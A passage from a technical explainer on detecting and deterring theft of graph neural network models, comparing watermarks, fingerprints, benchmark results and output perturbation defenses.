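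The table shows how much this matters for a key of 20 triggers.

| Chance of a hit on one trigger | 3 or more hits | 5 or more hits | 9 or more hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.4% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| 1 in 7 | 56% | 15% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 96% | 76% | 11% |

The formula's second weakness is that it treats the triggers as independent trials, although in a backdoor watermark they all carry the same pattern and have the same expected answer. If an unrelated model happens to react to the pattern on one node, it will probably react on most of the others, so 20 triggers then provide little more evidence than one.

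The owner can remedy both problems by training independent models, running the whole key on each, and accusing a suspect only if it scores clearly above all of them. The number of independent models limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of 15 passes, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, the owner needs about 300 models, none of which passes. The independent models should also resemble what an honest competitor would build, which may mean training them on the same public data as the target.

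### Fingerprints that leave training unchanged

A fingerprint needs no extra training of the target, but the owner has to find existing behavior that a copy would inherit and an independent model would not share. This is hard because two good models of the same task agree on most inputs even when neither copies the other, as the target and the surrogate made without queries did on Cora.

Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2024), in *GROVE*, proposed a fingerprint based on embeddings, which are a GNN's internal representations of the nodes. A thief who trains a model to imitate the target tends to reproduce its embeddings, while an independently trained model arranges them differently, even with the same data and architecture. Their method, GrOVe, has four steps:

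1. A judge trains several copies of the target by extraction, and several independent models.
2. The judge sends the same test nodes to all of them. For each node, the judge subtracts the target's embedding from the other model's and squares every entry.
3. The judge trains a small neural network to tell the squared differences of copies from those of independent models.
4. The judge does the same comparison with the suspect. If the network classes more than half of the nodes as similar, the judge declares the suspect a copy.

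A simple threshold on the distance between embeddings could not separate copies from independent models, because their distances overlapped. The trained network classified about 90% of the nodes as similar for a copy and about 10% for an independent model, so the exact cutoff for calling a model a copy hardly mattered.

A thief can try to disguise a copy's embeddings by pruning the copy, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Waheed and colleagues found that the basic version of GrOVe began to miss pruned copies once 20% to 30% of the weights were zero. Adding pruned copies to the training data fixed this for pruning of up to 40%. Beyond that, the copies lost too much accuracy to be worth stealing.

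An easier disguise is to reorder the numbers in every embedding. This loses no information, but it changes all the differences that GrOVe measures. Waheed and colleagues therefore require the judge to inspect the suspect model for added layers that rearrange its output.

*COPYCOP* (Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, 2026) tests ownership without this inspection. It uses stationary points, which are inputs where a small change to a node's features, in one particular direction, leaves the embedding almost unchanged. These points remain stationary when the target's embedding is rotated, rescaled or reordered, because a change that doesn't affect the original embedding doesn't affect the transformed version either.

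The owner first searches for stationary points of the target, starting from realistic graphs and adjusting the node features. The owner then sends each point to the suspect twice, with and without the nudge, and calculates the relative change:

q = ‖h(x + δw) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Here h is the suspect's embedding of the node, x is the node's features, w is the direction of the nudge and δ is its size. The test statistic is the average q at the target's stationary points divided by the average q at random points. If the nudge changes a suspect's embeddings by 0.1% at the stationary points and by 5% elsewhere, the ratio is 0.02, which suggests a copy. An independent model has its own stationary points, so its ratio should be much closer to 1. To choose the cutoff, the owner trains several independent models and calculates their ratios.

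Nandakumar and Chakrabarti prove that the test works if, among other conditions, the copy's embeddings, before any disguise, differ from the target's by much less than the size of the nudge. A rough copy might not meet that condition. The owner can generate new stationary points at any time, so a leaked set does no lasting damage.

GrOVe and COPYCOP both need embeddings, which many services never return. GrOVe also needs reference models of both kinds, as does GNNFingers, a fingerprinting method that Xiaoyu You and colleagues published in 2024. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both requirements. It tests the suspect model on a "signature", a set of nodes near the target's decision boundary, where two classes score almost equally. Independent models should disagree on these nodes, even though they should agree on clearer cases.

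To build the signature, the owner collects the nodes on which the target is least certain. (The published formula also includes the gap between the two highest class scores, but as printed that term is always zero.) The owner then adds nodes that resemble the uncertain ones in three respects: close embeddings, similar class probabilities, and many neighbors with a different predicted label. The similarity of the probabilities matters most. Used alone, it gave almost the same result from labels as all three together (53.6 against 54.9), while the neighbors' labels alone gave 16.4.

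These scores are ARUC values, which summarize how well a test separates copies from independent models. At each possible cutoff, one takes the share of copies that the test recognizes or the share of independent models that it clears, whichever is smaller. ARUC is the average of these values over all cutoffs. A test can separate the two groups perfectly and still have a low ARUC if the gap between them is narrow, so an ARUC of 54.9 does not mean that the test is right 54.9% of the time.

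Shen and colleagues also rescale the scores across all the models in the experiment, 15 copies and 15 independent ones. An owner with only one suspect model has no such pool, and must still test independent models to choose a cutoff.

### A certificate and its limits

In *CREDIT*, some of the same researchers (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a mathematical guarantee. They measure the mutual information between two models' embeddings, which is how much one model's embedding of an input reveals about the other's. The owner adds random noise to the target's embeddings before returning them, which limits the mutual information that any other model can reach. The owner then sets a threshold τ below that limit and treats any model that scores above τ as a copy. Training stays the same, but unlike the other fingerprints, this one changes the embeddings that honest customers receive.

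The proof bounds the false alarm rate by:

exp( −2nτ² / [2(2k + 1) · ln n]² )

In this formula, n is the number of test inputs and k is a setting of the method that estimates mutual information from nearby points. The formula assumes that an independent model's true mutual information with the target is close to zero.

The bound is weak with the paper's own numbers. Shen and colleagues suggest 1,000 test inputs, and the smallest k they tried is 3. A copy in their experiments scored 2.29, so τ must be lower than that for the test to catch it. At τ = 2.29, the bound guarantees only a false alarm rate below about 33%, and lowering τ weakens the guarantee. The measured scores are much more convincing than the bound, since an independent model scored between 0.04 and 0.05.

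The table compares what the four methods require and how well they performed in their original papers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the test requires | Original result |
|---|---|---|
| GrOVe | Embeddings from both models, and reference models of both kinds | No missed copies; false alarm rates of 0% to 3.4% on six graphs |
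| COPYCOP | Embeddings from the suspect on chosen graphs, and some independent models | Accurate on 14 datasets with five architectures, according to its designers |
| CITED | Labels or embeddings from the suspect on the signature nodes | ARUC on CiteSeer of 59.3 from labels and 66.5 from embeddings |
| CREDIT | Embeddings from both models, with noise added to the target's | AUC of 1 on image models; no AUC for graph models |

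On the same CiteSeer test, three watermarks had ARUC values between 15 and 21, and GrOVe had 63.1.

### How fingerprints do on stolen models

Zhao and colleagues ran the released code of GrOVe and CREDIT on surrogates extracted from GNNs. GrOVe identified 74.0% of the surrogates and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the independent models. CREDIT had an AUC of 0.778 on the ENZYMES dataset and 0.750 on PROTEINS, so on PROTEINS an independent model scored higher than a surrogate in about one in four comparisons.

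These results are clearly worse than the original ones. GrOVe missed no copies in its original experiments, but the thief in those experiments trained on the target's embeddings, so the copy learned to imitate exactly what GrOVe measures. A thief who sees only labels or class probabilities has less reason to reproduce the embeddings. Waheed and colleagues, who designed GrOVe, warn that it could miss low-fidelity copies. CREDIT's perfect score came from image models, and the independent models in that test had entirely different training configurations, which makes them easier to tell from copies.

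The share of flagged models that are innocent depends on how many innocent models are tested, as well as on the false alarm rate. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, of which ten are copies. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, GrOVe would flag about seven of the copies and four of the 990 innocent models, so roughly a third of the flagged models would be innocent. At the 3.4% rate that Waheed and colleagues measured on an Amazon product network, about 34 innocent models would be flagged. Even if all ten copies were flagged too, more than three quarters of the flagged models would be innocent.

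A positive result from the same test is much stronger evidence against a model the owner already has reason to suspect. If half of the suspects are copies, only about one flagged model in 200 is innocent. A sudden burst of queries from one customer, followed by a competing service that makes the same unusual mistakes, might justify that much suspicion. An owner who screens widely should use the result to decide whom to investigate, then apply a different test, such as checking for a watermark if the target model has one.

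### A tampering test is not an ownership test

GraphIP-Bench also includes Integrity, a fingerprint that Bang Wu and colleagues published in 2024 to detect tampering. An owner who runs a model on someone else's servers can query it from time to time and check that the answers still match a stored fingerprint. A good tampering test reacts to the smallest change in the model, whereas an ownership test needs a signal that remains after a thief has trained a completely new model. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti treat the two as separate problems for this reason.

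The protected model scores 100% in the benchmark's corrected results, but this only compares the fingerprint with itself. (An earlier summary in the same paper still lists a median of 66.7%.) Over 120 runs on each graph, the surrogates matched an average of 48.0% of the fingerprint on Computers and 51.0% on Photo. None matched the target on every test node. An owner can conclude from this that the surrogates are not the original model, but that was already known.

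To conclude that suspect models are copies, the owner would need to know how much of the fingerprint an independent model matches, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. On CoauthorPhysics, surrogates from the best attacks matched about 94% of the fingerprint and those from the worst about 32%. Even a high match may not indicate copying, because ordinary models are right on about 90% of the nodes in that graph, and two such models must agree on at least 80% of the nodes whether or not one is a copy. The fingerprint nodes may be harder than average, but the owner would have to test independent models to find out by how much.

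Experiments on image models suggest that tampering tests are poor at recognizing copies of a model. Shen and colleagues adapted one such test, MiSentry, for this purpose and measured AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61 on four architectures, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### What "verification" means for the other two families

Output perturbation is not designed to leave a mark that an owner could later find in a copy. An owner verifies it by running an attack twice with the same queries, once on the original answers and once on the perturbed ones, and comparing the fidelity of the two surrogates. The comparison should also include the accuracy that honest customers lose. Noise that lowers the thief's fidelity from 92% to 80% is useful if customers lose one point of accuracy, but if they also lose 12 points, the thief is no worse off than a paying customer.

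The result also depends on whether the owner compares the surrogate's answers with those of the perturbed model or the original. A surrogate that learns the service's wrong answers has high fidelity to the perturbed model and low fidelity to the original. Fidelity to the perturbed model shows whether the thief can still imitate the service, while fidelity to the original shows whether the thief has obtained the model the owner wanted to protect.

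To test query-pattern detection, the owner needs traffic records that show which customers were stealing the model. The hit rate is the share of thieves the detector catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest customers it flags as thieves. Honest customers usually far outnumber thieves, so even with a low false alarm rate, most of the blocked accounts can belong to honest customers.

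Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report a "verification proxy" for all seven methods in these two families. For methods without a watermark, this is the share of marker inputs for which the protected service still returns the expected label. The table gives the results for Cora, where an undefended model is 79.4% accurate.

| Defense | Accuracy of the protected service (%) | Verification proxy (%) |
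|---|---|---|
| A little noise | 79.4 | 98.6 |
| More noise | 79.2 | 93.9 |
| Scores rounded to two bits | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| Label only | 79.6 | 100.0 |
| PRADA (query detection) | 40.2 | 43.0 |
| Adaptive misinformation (query detection) | 41.0 | 48.5 |
| Gradient redirection (query detection) | 79.8 | 100.0 |

A service that returns only the label scores 100% on all ten graphs, because withholding the class scores does not change which label is highest. Every marker keeps its label, as it would with no defense. The proxy therefore mostly measures how little a defense disturbs the answers. PRADA scores 43.0% on Cora, where it halves the accuracy, and 100% on CiteSeer, where it leaves the accuracy intact.

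Zhao and colleagues warn that preserving a marker "does not establish ownership". In discussing their results, they still rank label-only output alongside backdoor triggers as the most reliable for verification. This ranking is misleading because the backdoor figure comes from a secret behavior that unrelated models lack, while the label-only figure is not evidence of where a model came from.

### When the accuser is dishonest

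All of these calculations assume that the accuser prepared the test honestly. Suppose a company that wants to remove a competitor from the market sends 20 strange inputs to the competitor's service, records the answers, and presents the list as its secret key. The competitor's model will pass all 20 tests. The formula does not apply here, because the accuser chose the expected answers after seeing the model's answers. If it did apply, the probability of passing by luck with seven classes would be about one in 80 quadrillion. The accuser can also train its own model on the list so that it passes too.

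The standard reply is to make owners commit to the key in advance. The owner feeds the key into a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code, but changing the key would change the code. The owner has the code timestamped, for example by a public service, and reveals the key only in a dispute. A trustworthy timestamp shows that the key is older than the suspect model.

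Waheed and colleagues apply the same idea to whole models. Every developer registers a hash of its model before offering it as a service. In a dispute, a neutral judge checks both registrations and rejects the claim unless the accuser's registration is older. The judge also compares the suspect's registered model with the deployed one, so a thief cannot submit a different model for the test.

If registering keys is easy, registration alone does not stop an accuser from registering 1,000 random keys and revealing only one that works. With 20 triggers, seven classes and a cutoff of nine hits, the probability that at least one key passes against an unrelated model is about 60%. The judge therefore has to know how many keys the accuser has registered and raise the cutoff accordingly.

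An accuser can also choose a key that any good model would pass. Datasets contain mislabeled examples, and good models often predict the correct label instead of the official one. A key made of such examples with their correct labels looks like a list of secret wrong answers, but independent models trained years later will match it too. A timestamp doesn't expose the trick, because the key really is older than those models. The judge can expose it by running the key on independent models that the accuser did not supply.

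A neutral judge who chooses the test inputs removes most of these opportunities. Waheed and colleagues point out that in earlier ownership schemes the accuser generates the watermark or fingerprint and could rig it, whereas with GrOVe the judge picks the test nodes. A judge could also generate fresh stationary points for COPYCOP. The judge can't choose the inputs for a watermark, because only the owner's secret inputs reveal it. An owner who relies on a watermark therefore depends more on an early commitment and on the judge's tests of independent models.

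Even a fair test shows only that two models are related, so registration dates are needed to determine which came first. A thief who extracts an unregistered model and registers the surrogate could accuse the real owner of theft. Owners should therefore register a model before they give anyone access to it, and again after each retraining, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

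## Checking whether a watermark survives the theft

A thief who copies a model's weights also copies the watermark and has to remove it. If the thief instead extracts the model by training a surrogate on its answers, the surrogate can pick up the watermark only through those answers. A watermark can survive one kind of theft but not the other, so the owner needs a separate test for each.

### Removing a watermark from copied weights

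A thief's simplest option is fine-tuning, which means training the copied model further on new data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked GraphSAGE models on half of the test nodes, and the feature trigger still had a verification rate of 98.5% on Cora and 99.5% on CiteSeer. The watermarks for whole-graph models lost less than five points. Triggers rarely appear in new data, so fine-tuning does little to change how a model responds to them.

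A thief can also prune the model's smallest weights. On Cora, after Xu and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a GCN or a GAT, the trigger still worked on more than 90% of marked nodes. The watermark in GraphSAGE was more vulnerable to pruning.

| Weights removed from GraphSAGE (%) | Accuracy on Cora (%) | Verification rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9 | 97.2 |
| 60 | 80.9 | 98.0 |
| 70 | 80.4 | 71.5 |
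| 80 | 78.2 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 72.0 | 34.6 |

Xu and colleagues classify a GraphSAGE model on Cora as a copy if its verification rate is above 48%. A stolen model with 80% of its weights removed is not classified as a copy and is still 78.2% accurate. They conclude that a thief has to lose considerable accuracy to remove the watermark, but here the loss is less than six percentage points, which some thieves would accept.

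A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can also alter the incoming queries instead of the weights. In randomized subsampling, the service keeps a random part of each node's features, sets the rest to zero, repeats this several times and returns the most common answer. If it keeps 20% of the features, only about four of the trigger's 20 features remain in each version. Xu and colleagues found that this sharply reduced the verification rate in node classification, while ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of a model without a watermark. It was much less useful against whole-graph models, where dropping nodes usually ruined ordinary accuracy too.

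Li and Liu got worse results for the feature trigger when they fine-tuned models for 200 rounds. They report how often the verdict was correct across watermarked and independent models. Neither of the watermarks below led to a false accusation, so every wrong verdict was a missed copy. The shares of copies recognized below are calculated from their figures, assuming equal numbers of watermarked and independent models, as in their main experiment.

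| Graph | Feature trigger: copies recognized (%) | WGLE in the training graph: copies recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26 | 96 |
| DBLP | 98 | 16 |
| Photo | 93 | 100 |
| Computers | 40 | 100 |
| CoauthorCS | 100 | 100 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 100 | 100 |

The two versions of WGLE that use a generated graph recognized every copy. The trigger's 26% on Cora is hard to reconcile with the 98.5% verification rate that Xu and colleagues measured on the same dataset. The two studies used different architectures and data splits, and an owner can't tell in advance which result applies to a new model.

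Pruning doesn't produce a clear winner either. With 80% of the weights removed on DBLP, a citation network, the trigger test missed every copy and WGLE in the training graph missed none. With 70% removed on CoauthorCS, the trigger test recognized 71% of copies and WGLE almost none. But the CoauthorCS model was already down to about 60% accuracy when a smaller cut, of 60%, first hid the WGLE mark, so few thieves would want it. (Li and Liu's summary puts the loss at 15%, which doesn't fit a model that started at about 90%.)

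Li and Liu also tested overwriting, in which the thief adds a second WGLE watermark to try to destroy the first. The original string remained at least 82.5% correct in every case, and the thief's copy lost up to five points of accuracy. The copy then carried both watermarks, so the owner would need an earlier registration date to win an ownership dispute.

An owner can test a watermark against many removal techniques before relying on it. Bachina and colleagues tested GENIE, their watermark for link prediction, against 21.

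### Why a surrogate can miss the watermark

Extraction is harder on a watermark because the thief never touches the weights that store it. The thief trains the surrogate g to imitate the target f on a set of queries Q by minimizing:

(1/|Q|) · Σ_{x in Q} ℓ(g(x), f(x))

Here ℓ measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the target's. A secret input outside Q adds nothing to this sum, so training doesn't push the surrogate toward the secret answer.

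In the earlier example, the owner set 20 word features to 0.37 and trained the model to label papers with this mark "rule learning". A thief who queries 680 ordinary Cora papers sends only zeros and ones. The surrogate can therefore reproduce every label even though its training data contains no input that activates the trigger. When the owner tests the surrogate with a marked paper about neural networks, it will probably label the paper "neural networks".

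The watermark can still transfer to the stolen copy. The thief's queries may happen to include marked nodes, or the watermark may slightly change the target's scores on ordinary inputs. Invented queries can also activate the trigger by accident, because they needn't look like real data. There is some evidence for this on AmazonRatings, where one data-free attack copied the feature trigger at a rate of 99.2%, compared with 70.8% for the simplest attack with real data.

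### What remained on the surrogates

Zhao and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive theft by running all twelve attacks on every watermarked target and then checking the surrogate models for the watermark. These are their results for the Computers dataset at a budget of 0.25.

| Watermark | Median surrogate fidelity (%) | Verification rate on the target (%) | Watermark survival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
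| Feature trigger | 71.1 | 100 | 59.2 |
| Random graph | 85.3 | 100 | 14.7 |
| SurviveWM | 74.6 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Imperceptible trigger | 84.3 | 100 | 0.0 |

Computers has ten classes, so an unrelated model should match about 10% of a key with evenly spread labels, which is exactly SurviveWM's result. The random graph's 14.7% could also be chance. The individual scores are consistent with a 50-node key, on which 14.7% is about seven matches, and an unrelated model would get seven or more about 23% of the time. The random graph's survival was close to chance on most of the other datasets too, including Cora, PubMed and CoauthorCS, as expected, since the thief has no reason to query the owner's random graph.

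The feature trigger did much better. The share of triggers to which the surrogate gave the secret answer ranged from 5% for Realistic, an attack that reconstructs missing edges, to 70% for MEA2, one of Wu's attacks. For most of the other attacks, it was between half and two thirds.

Giving the thief more queries or more detailed answers did not reliably restore the watermarks. Zhao and colleagues tested three query budgets with three kinds of output, and the feature trigger's survival never exceeded 5.9% on RomanEmpire or 33% on Cora.

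### How many triggers were there?

On Cora, the feature trigger's key seems to have contained a single trigger, as it did on CiteSeer and PubMed. Survival was 0% for the simplest attack and 100% for one data-free attack. The standard deviations reached 58 percentage points, which is consistent with each run scoring either 0% or 100%.

The owner marks 1% of the training nodes, and Cora's standard split has only 140 training nodes. On the larger graphs, Zhao and colleagues train on 100 nodes per class, and the scores move in steps that match a key made of 1% of those nodes. The table gives the implied key sizes and the median survival over the twelve attacks, calculated from the individual results.

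| Graph | Training nodes | Implied number of triggers | Median survival (%) | One divided by the number of classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 1 | 25 | 14 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 500 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
| Photo | 800 | 8 | 48 | 13 |
| Computers | 1,000 | 10 | 59 | 10 |
| CoauthorCS | 1,500 | 15 | 41 | 7 |

The Cora result provides almost no evidence about survival, because each run amounts to one trial. The other four results are more informative, and in all of them the trigger survived far more often than the rough chance rate. Its median survival rate was also high on AmazonRatings, at 70% against a rough chance rate of 20%. RomanEmpire was the exception, at about 5%, which is roughly the chance rate for 18 classes. Its scores move in much smaller steps, so a short key can't explain the failure.

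If the triggers were independent, six hits on ten would be strong evidence for the owner, because an unrelated model with a 10% chance of hitting each trigger would do as well only about once in 7,000 tests. But triggers that share a pattern are not independent, and a broken model that assigns every node to the target class would hit all ten. This could well happen on Computers, where the default GCN is unstable, so the owner would still need to test unrelated models.

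Li and Liu's experiments are less encouraging. Their thief had 80% of the training nodes, received full class probabilities, and trained a GraphSAGE surrogate. The feature trigger identified no surrogates on any of six graphs, five of which also appear in the table above. Part of the disagreement comes from the cutoff. Li and Liu require a verification rate above 50%, and the medians for Photo and CoauthorCS would also fail that test, but those for Computers and CoauthorPhysics would pass. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the models and how each team embedded the trigger.

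### Was SurviveWM ever embedded?

In the joint test on Computers, SurviveWM falls from 100% on the target to 10% on the surrogates. But in the separate measurements described earlier, the protected model passed only 11% of its watermark tests. If that figure describes the model that the attacks copied, the target had no working watermark and the surrogates lost almost nothing. The reported fall of 90 points is therefore unreliable.

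Cora provides better evidence. The protected model passed 54% of its tests there, well above the 14% expected by chance, while most surrogates passed between 13% and 15%. The watermark was present in the target model and disappeared during extraction.

Several other figures in the benchmark need care:

- In the discussion of their results, Zhao and colleagues give the feature trigger's survival on Computers as 55% instead of 59.2%. The individual attacks support the higher figure as a median.
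- They write that the imperceptible trigger drops to zero on PubMed, but their table shows survival between 67% and 100% for ten of the twelve attacks. Nearly every run scored all or nothing, and PubMed has only three classes, so this isn't good evidence of survival either.
- Surrogates from MEA2 score exactly 0% on the random graph and SurviveWM on every graph with reported results. On PubMed, even a model that guesses should score about 33%. In Wu's original design, this attack gives each known node an identifying code instead of features, so the surrogate probably can't process the owner's secret inputs at all.

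None of this rescues the random graph or SurviveWM, which stay near chance on graph after graph.

### Repeating the original experiments

The papers that introduced SurviveWM and the feature trigger reported that these watermarks survive extraction, so Zhao and colleagues retested both under conditions closer to the original ones.

The SurviveWM tests again used whole-graph classification, with the original architecture and settings, and included versions of all twelve attacks with ten random seeds. On MSRC-9, a dataset of images represented as graphs, the target had a verification rate of 88.2%, so the watermark was certainly present. The surrogates' median verification rate was 5.9%, below the 12.5% expected by chance with eight classes, although their median fidelity was 88.9%. These rates are consistent with a key of 17 graphs, with the target classifying 15 correctly and the typical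 surrogate classifying one correctly.

Data-free attacks were the exception, with surrogates scoring between 41% and 47%, or seven to eight hits out of 17. An unrelated model would get eight or more only about once in 2,000 tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SurviveWM's extra loss term moves the secret inputs into a region that invented queries also reach. If so, the design ties the watermark to something a thief copies, but only when the thief uses artificial data. The attack closest to the original paper's trains the same architecture on ordinary graphs and labels, and its surrogates scored 0%.

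The results on two other datasets were mixed. On ENZYMES, the rate fell from 57.3% on the target to 16.7% on surrogates, which is the chance rate. On PROTEINS, it fell from 83.1% to 65.2%, still above the 50% chance rate.

The original paper's pass-or-fail score makes survival look better than this. A watermark counts as effective if the suspect model matches more of the key than both a clean model and a random model. A surrogate that had inherited nothing of the watermark would still score the highest of the three up to a third of the time by chance. On MSRC-9, surrogates passed in 42% of runs, but in only 22% when the data-free attacks were excluded. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the original success rate of more than 90% describes the protected model, not the surrogate.

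For the feature trigger, they repeated a knowledge distillation test, in which the thief trains a student with the same architecture as the target, using the target's full scores for half of the test nodes. Xu and colleagues had found that the watermark passed to the student almost perfectly, at 99.6% on Cora and 99.5% on CiteSeer with a GCN. In the rerun, the results varied widely from one graph to the next.

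| Graph | Verification rate on the target (%) | Verification rate on the surrogate (%) | Rate for an untrained model (%) | Runs in which the mark counted as surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 90.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Photo | 87.5 | 37.5 | 10.0 | 3 of 5 |
| PubMed | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 3 of 5 |
| CiteSeer | 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 of 5 |
| RomanEmpire | 100 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 of 5 |

The CiteSeer results probably differ so much, 99.5% versus 0%, because the rerun marked far fewer training nodes. Xu and colleagues marked 15% of them, or about 100 nodes. Zhao and colleagues kept the benchmark's default of 1%, which is a single node in CiteSeer's much smaller standard training set. They reproduced the original theft but used a far weaker watermark, so their result doesn't refute the original claim.

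The 100% on PubMed is equally weak evidence. With one trigger per run, a median of 100% requires only three hits in five runs, and a model guessing among three classes would get that about 21% of the time. On Computers, two of the five targets had collapsed during training and gave nearly every node the same label, so their surrogates could pass without the watermark surviving. The other three surrogates scored 80%, 70% and 30%, which still suggests that some of the watermark survived.

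Neither set of results shows how well a strongly embedded trigger would survive a wide range of attacks. An owner can test this for a particular model by embedding a key of at least 20 inputs, extracting several surrogates with different attacks, and comparing the surrogates' scores on the key with those of independent models. The simple attacks take only a minute or two on graphs of this size, so testing is little trouble compared with relying on a watermark that no surrogate inherits.

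### Watermarks designed to pass into the surrogate

If a surrogate learns only from ordinary queries, the most promising place for a watermark is in the answers to those queries. The version of WGLE that uses the training graph embeds its watermark there by slightly changing the similarity between neighboring nodes' predictions. A thief who queries those nodes and imitates the returned probabilities will tend to copy the changes.

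Li and Liu tested how much of the 200-bit string the surrogate inherits. A model passes if at least 75% of the bits match, and a model that has no information about the string should match about half.

| Graph | Bits matched by the target (%) | Bits matched by the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.1 | 87.2 |
| DBLP | 98.6 | 89.8 |
| Photo | 97.4 | 88.8 |
| Computers | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| CoauthorCS | 100 | 89.5 |
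| CoauthorPhysics | 99.0 | 92.2 |

The test recognized every surrogate on five graphs and almost none on Computers, where the target itself had learned the string poorly. Even there, the surrogates matched about 136 of the 200 bits. Fair coin flips would match that many less than once in a million attempts, so a lower cutoff might have caught these copies. But the bits don't behave like independent fair coin flips, since edges can share nodes, and one model matched only 81 bits before Li and Liu had embedded anything. An owner who wants to lower the cutoff should first measure how far the number of matching bits varies from 100 in independent models.

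The experiment also favors the watermark because the thief queries most of the graph that contains the marked edges. A thief with different data or invented graphs might never query those edges. The thief in the experiment also received full probabilities. If a service returns only labels, the thief mostly can't see WGLE's small changes, and the surrogate has little chance to learn them. The owner may therefore have to choose between using this watermark and hiding the probabilities.

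A defender can also look for a mark that the target model already has. The CITED fingerprint uses nodes near the decision boundary, because a model that imitates the target's ordinary behavior should also reproduce its predictions on those nodes. This avoids the problem of secret inputs that the thief never queries, but Zhao and colleagues did not test CITED against their twelve attacks.

The owner can also put the watermark in the service's answers. Szyller, Atli and colleagues proposed this for image models in *DAWN* (2019). The service deliberately returns a wrong label for under 0.5% of queries and records which ones. A secret key determines the choice, so a customer who repeats a query gets the same wrong answer. If a thief trains a surrogate on the answers, it learns these mistakes, and the owner can later test for them. Since each customer sends different queries, the mistakes can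 also show whose account the thief used.

This solves the basic problem with secret inputs, because the watermark consists of queries that the thief has sent. It works less well on small graphs. If the owner falsifies 0.5% of answers, a thief who sends 680 queries to a model trained on Cora receives only three or four falsified answers, too few to prove theft when there are seven classes. To plant 20, the owner would have to falsify about 3% of answers, and honest customers would get the same share.

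Because of message passing, a surrogate GNN may fail to memorize one wrong label when the node's neighbors all indicate the correct one. A thief who supplies the graph could also query the same node several times with slightly different edges and keep the most common answer. None of the twelve defenses in GraphIP-Bench plants a watermark in this way, so its results don't show how serious these problems would be.

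## Perturbing or rounding the model's answers

Output perturbation changes a model's answers to make a stolen copy worse, whereas planting a few wrong labels helps the owner recognize a copy later. A service can add noise, round its outputs, return only labels, or choose the change that most disrupts a thief's training. In GraphIP-Bench, none of these methods reliably prevents a thief from making a good copy of a node classifier.

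### What scores reveal beyond the label

Suppose a model sorts papers into neural networks, rule learning and theory. It gives one paper the scores (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and another (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). Both papers get the label "neural networks", so a thief who sees only labels cannot tell that the model was less sure about the first. The scores show that the model almost chose rule learning for that paper, so it must lie near the boundary between the two classes.

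A surrogate g learns from an answer y by reducing the cross-entropy:

−Σᵢ yᵢ · log gᵢ(x)

If the target returns its full scores, the training loss is smallest when the surrogate's scores equal the target's. When it returns only the label, y becomes (1, 0, 0), and training pushes the surrogate's score for that class toward 1, even though the target's own score was well below 1.

But fidelity counts only the top label, so the extra information may matter little. When Zhao and colleagues varied what an undefended service returns, fidelity on Cora changed by at most 1.7 points at any query budget. The largest difference was 12.1 points on RomanEmpire and 21.0 on Computers, where the default GCN is unstable.

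Honest customers often need the scores. A bank might block a payment that scores 0.97 for fraud and send one that scores 0.45 to a human reviewer. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, argue that withholding scores harms such customers and makes models harder for outsiders to examine. They report that OpenAI's service at the time returned only the top 2% of a language model's scores, and AI21 Studio's only 0.03%.

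### Noise, rounding and label-only answers

The simplest method adds random noise. Zhao and colleagues add it to the logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities:

ỹ = softmax(a + η), with each ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here a is the list of logits, and σ, the standard deviation of the noise, is 0.05 in the light version and 0.20 in the strong one. For the paper with scores (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the top two logits differ by ln(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12. Light noise reverses their order about 5% of the time and strong noise about 34% of the time. If the noise is −0.05, +0.10 and 0, the service returns (0.42, 0.43, 0.15), and the label changes to rule learning. The label of a paper with a top score of 0.97 would almost never change.

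A thief can remove much of the noise by repeating a query. Averaging 16 answers cuts the noise to a quarter, reducing σ from 0.20 to 0.05. The service can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query, but a thief would be able to evade this defense, like planted labels, by slightly altering the edges. Some designs, such as ADAGE, increase the perturbation as a customer makes more queries.

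Rounding to b bits leaves 2ᵇ possible values for each score. If they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the rule is:

ỹᵢ = round((2ᵇ − 1) · yᵢ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Two bits allow the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0), and the top two classes are tied. Software that breaks ties by taking the first class in the list will still return "neural networks", but only because that class is listed first. A paper with scores of (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) produces the same rounded scores, and there the software would choose the wrong class. Rounding reduces accuracy for honest customers by creating these ties.

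The benchmark probably spaces its levels differently. In a test on Cora, accuracy was 77.5% with one bit, 72.8% with two and 80.1% with four. Under the rule above, one-bit rounding could never preserve more labels than two-bit rounding, because any class that stays on top with one bit also stays on top with two. Levels at multiples of 1/2 for one bit and 1/4 for two could produce this pattern. With those levels, the example would still end in a tie, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.25).

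Label-only output replaces the scores with (1, 0, 0). It never changes the label, so customers lose no accuracy, but they can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

### Steering the thief's training

Random noise ignores how a surrogate learns. Gradient redirection, the method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced, calculates which small change to the scores would do the most damage. After each example, training moves the surrogate's weights θ by a step proportional to:

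Σᵢ yᵢ · ∇θ log gᵢ(x)

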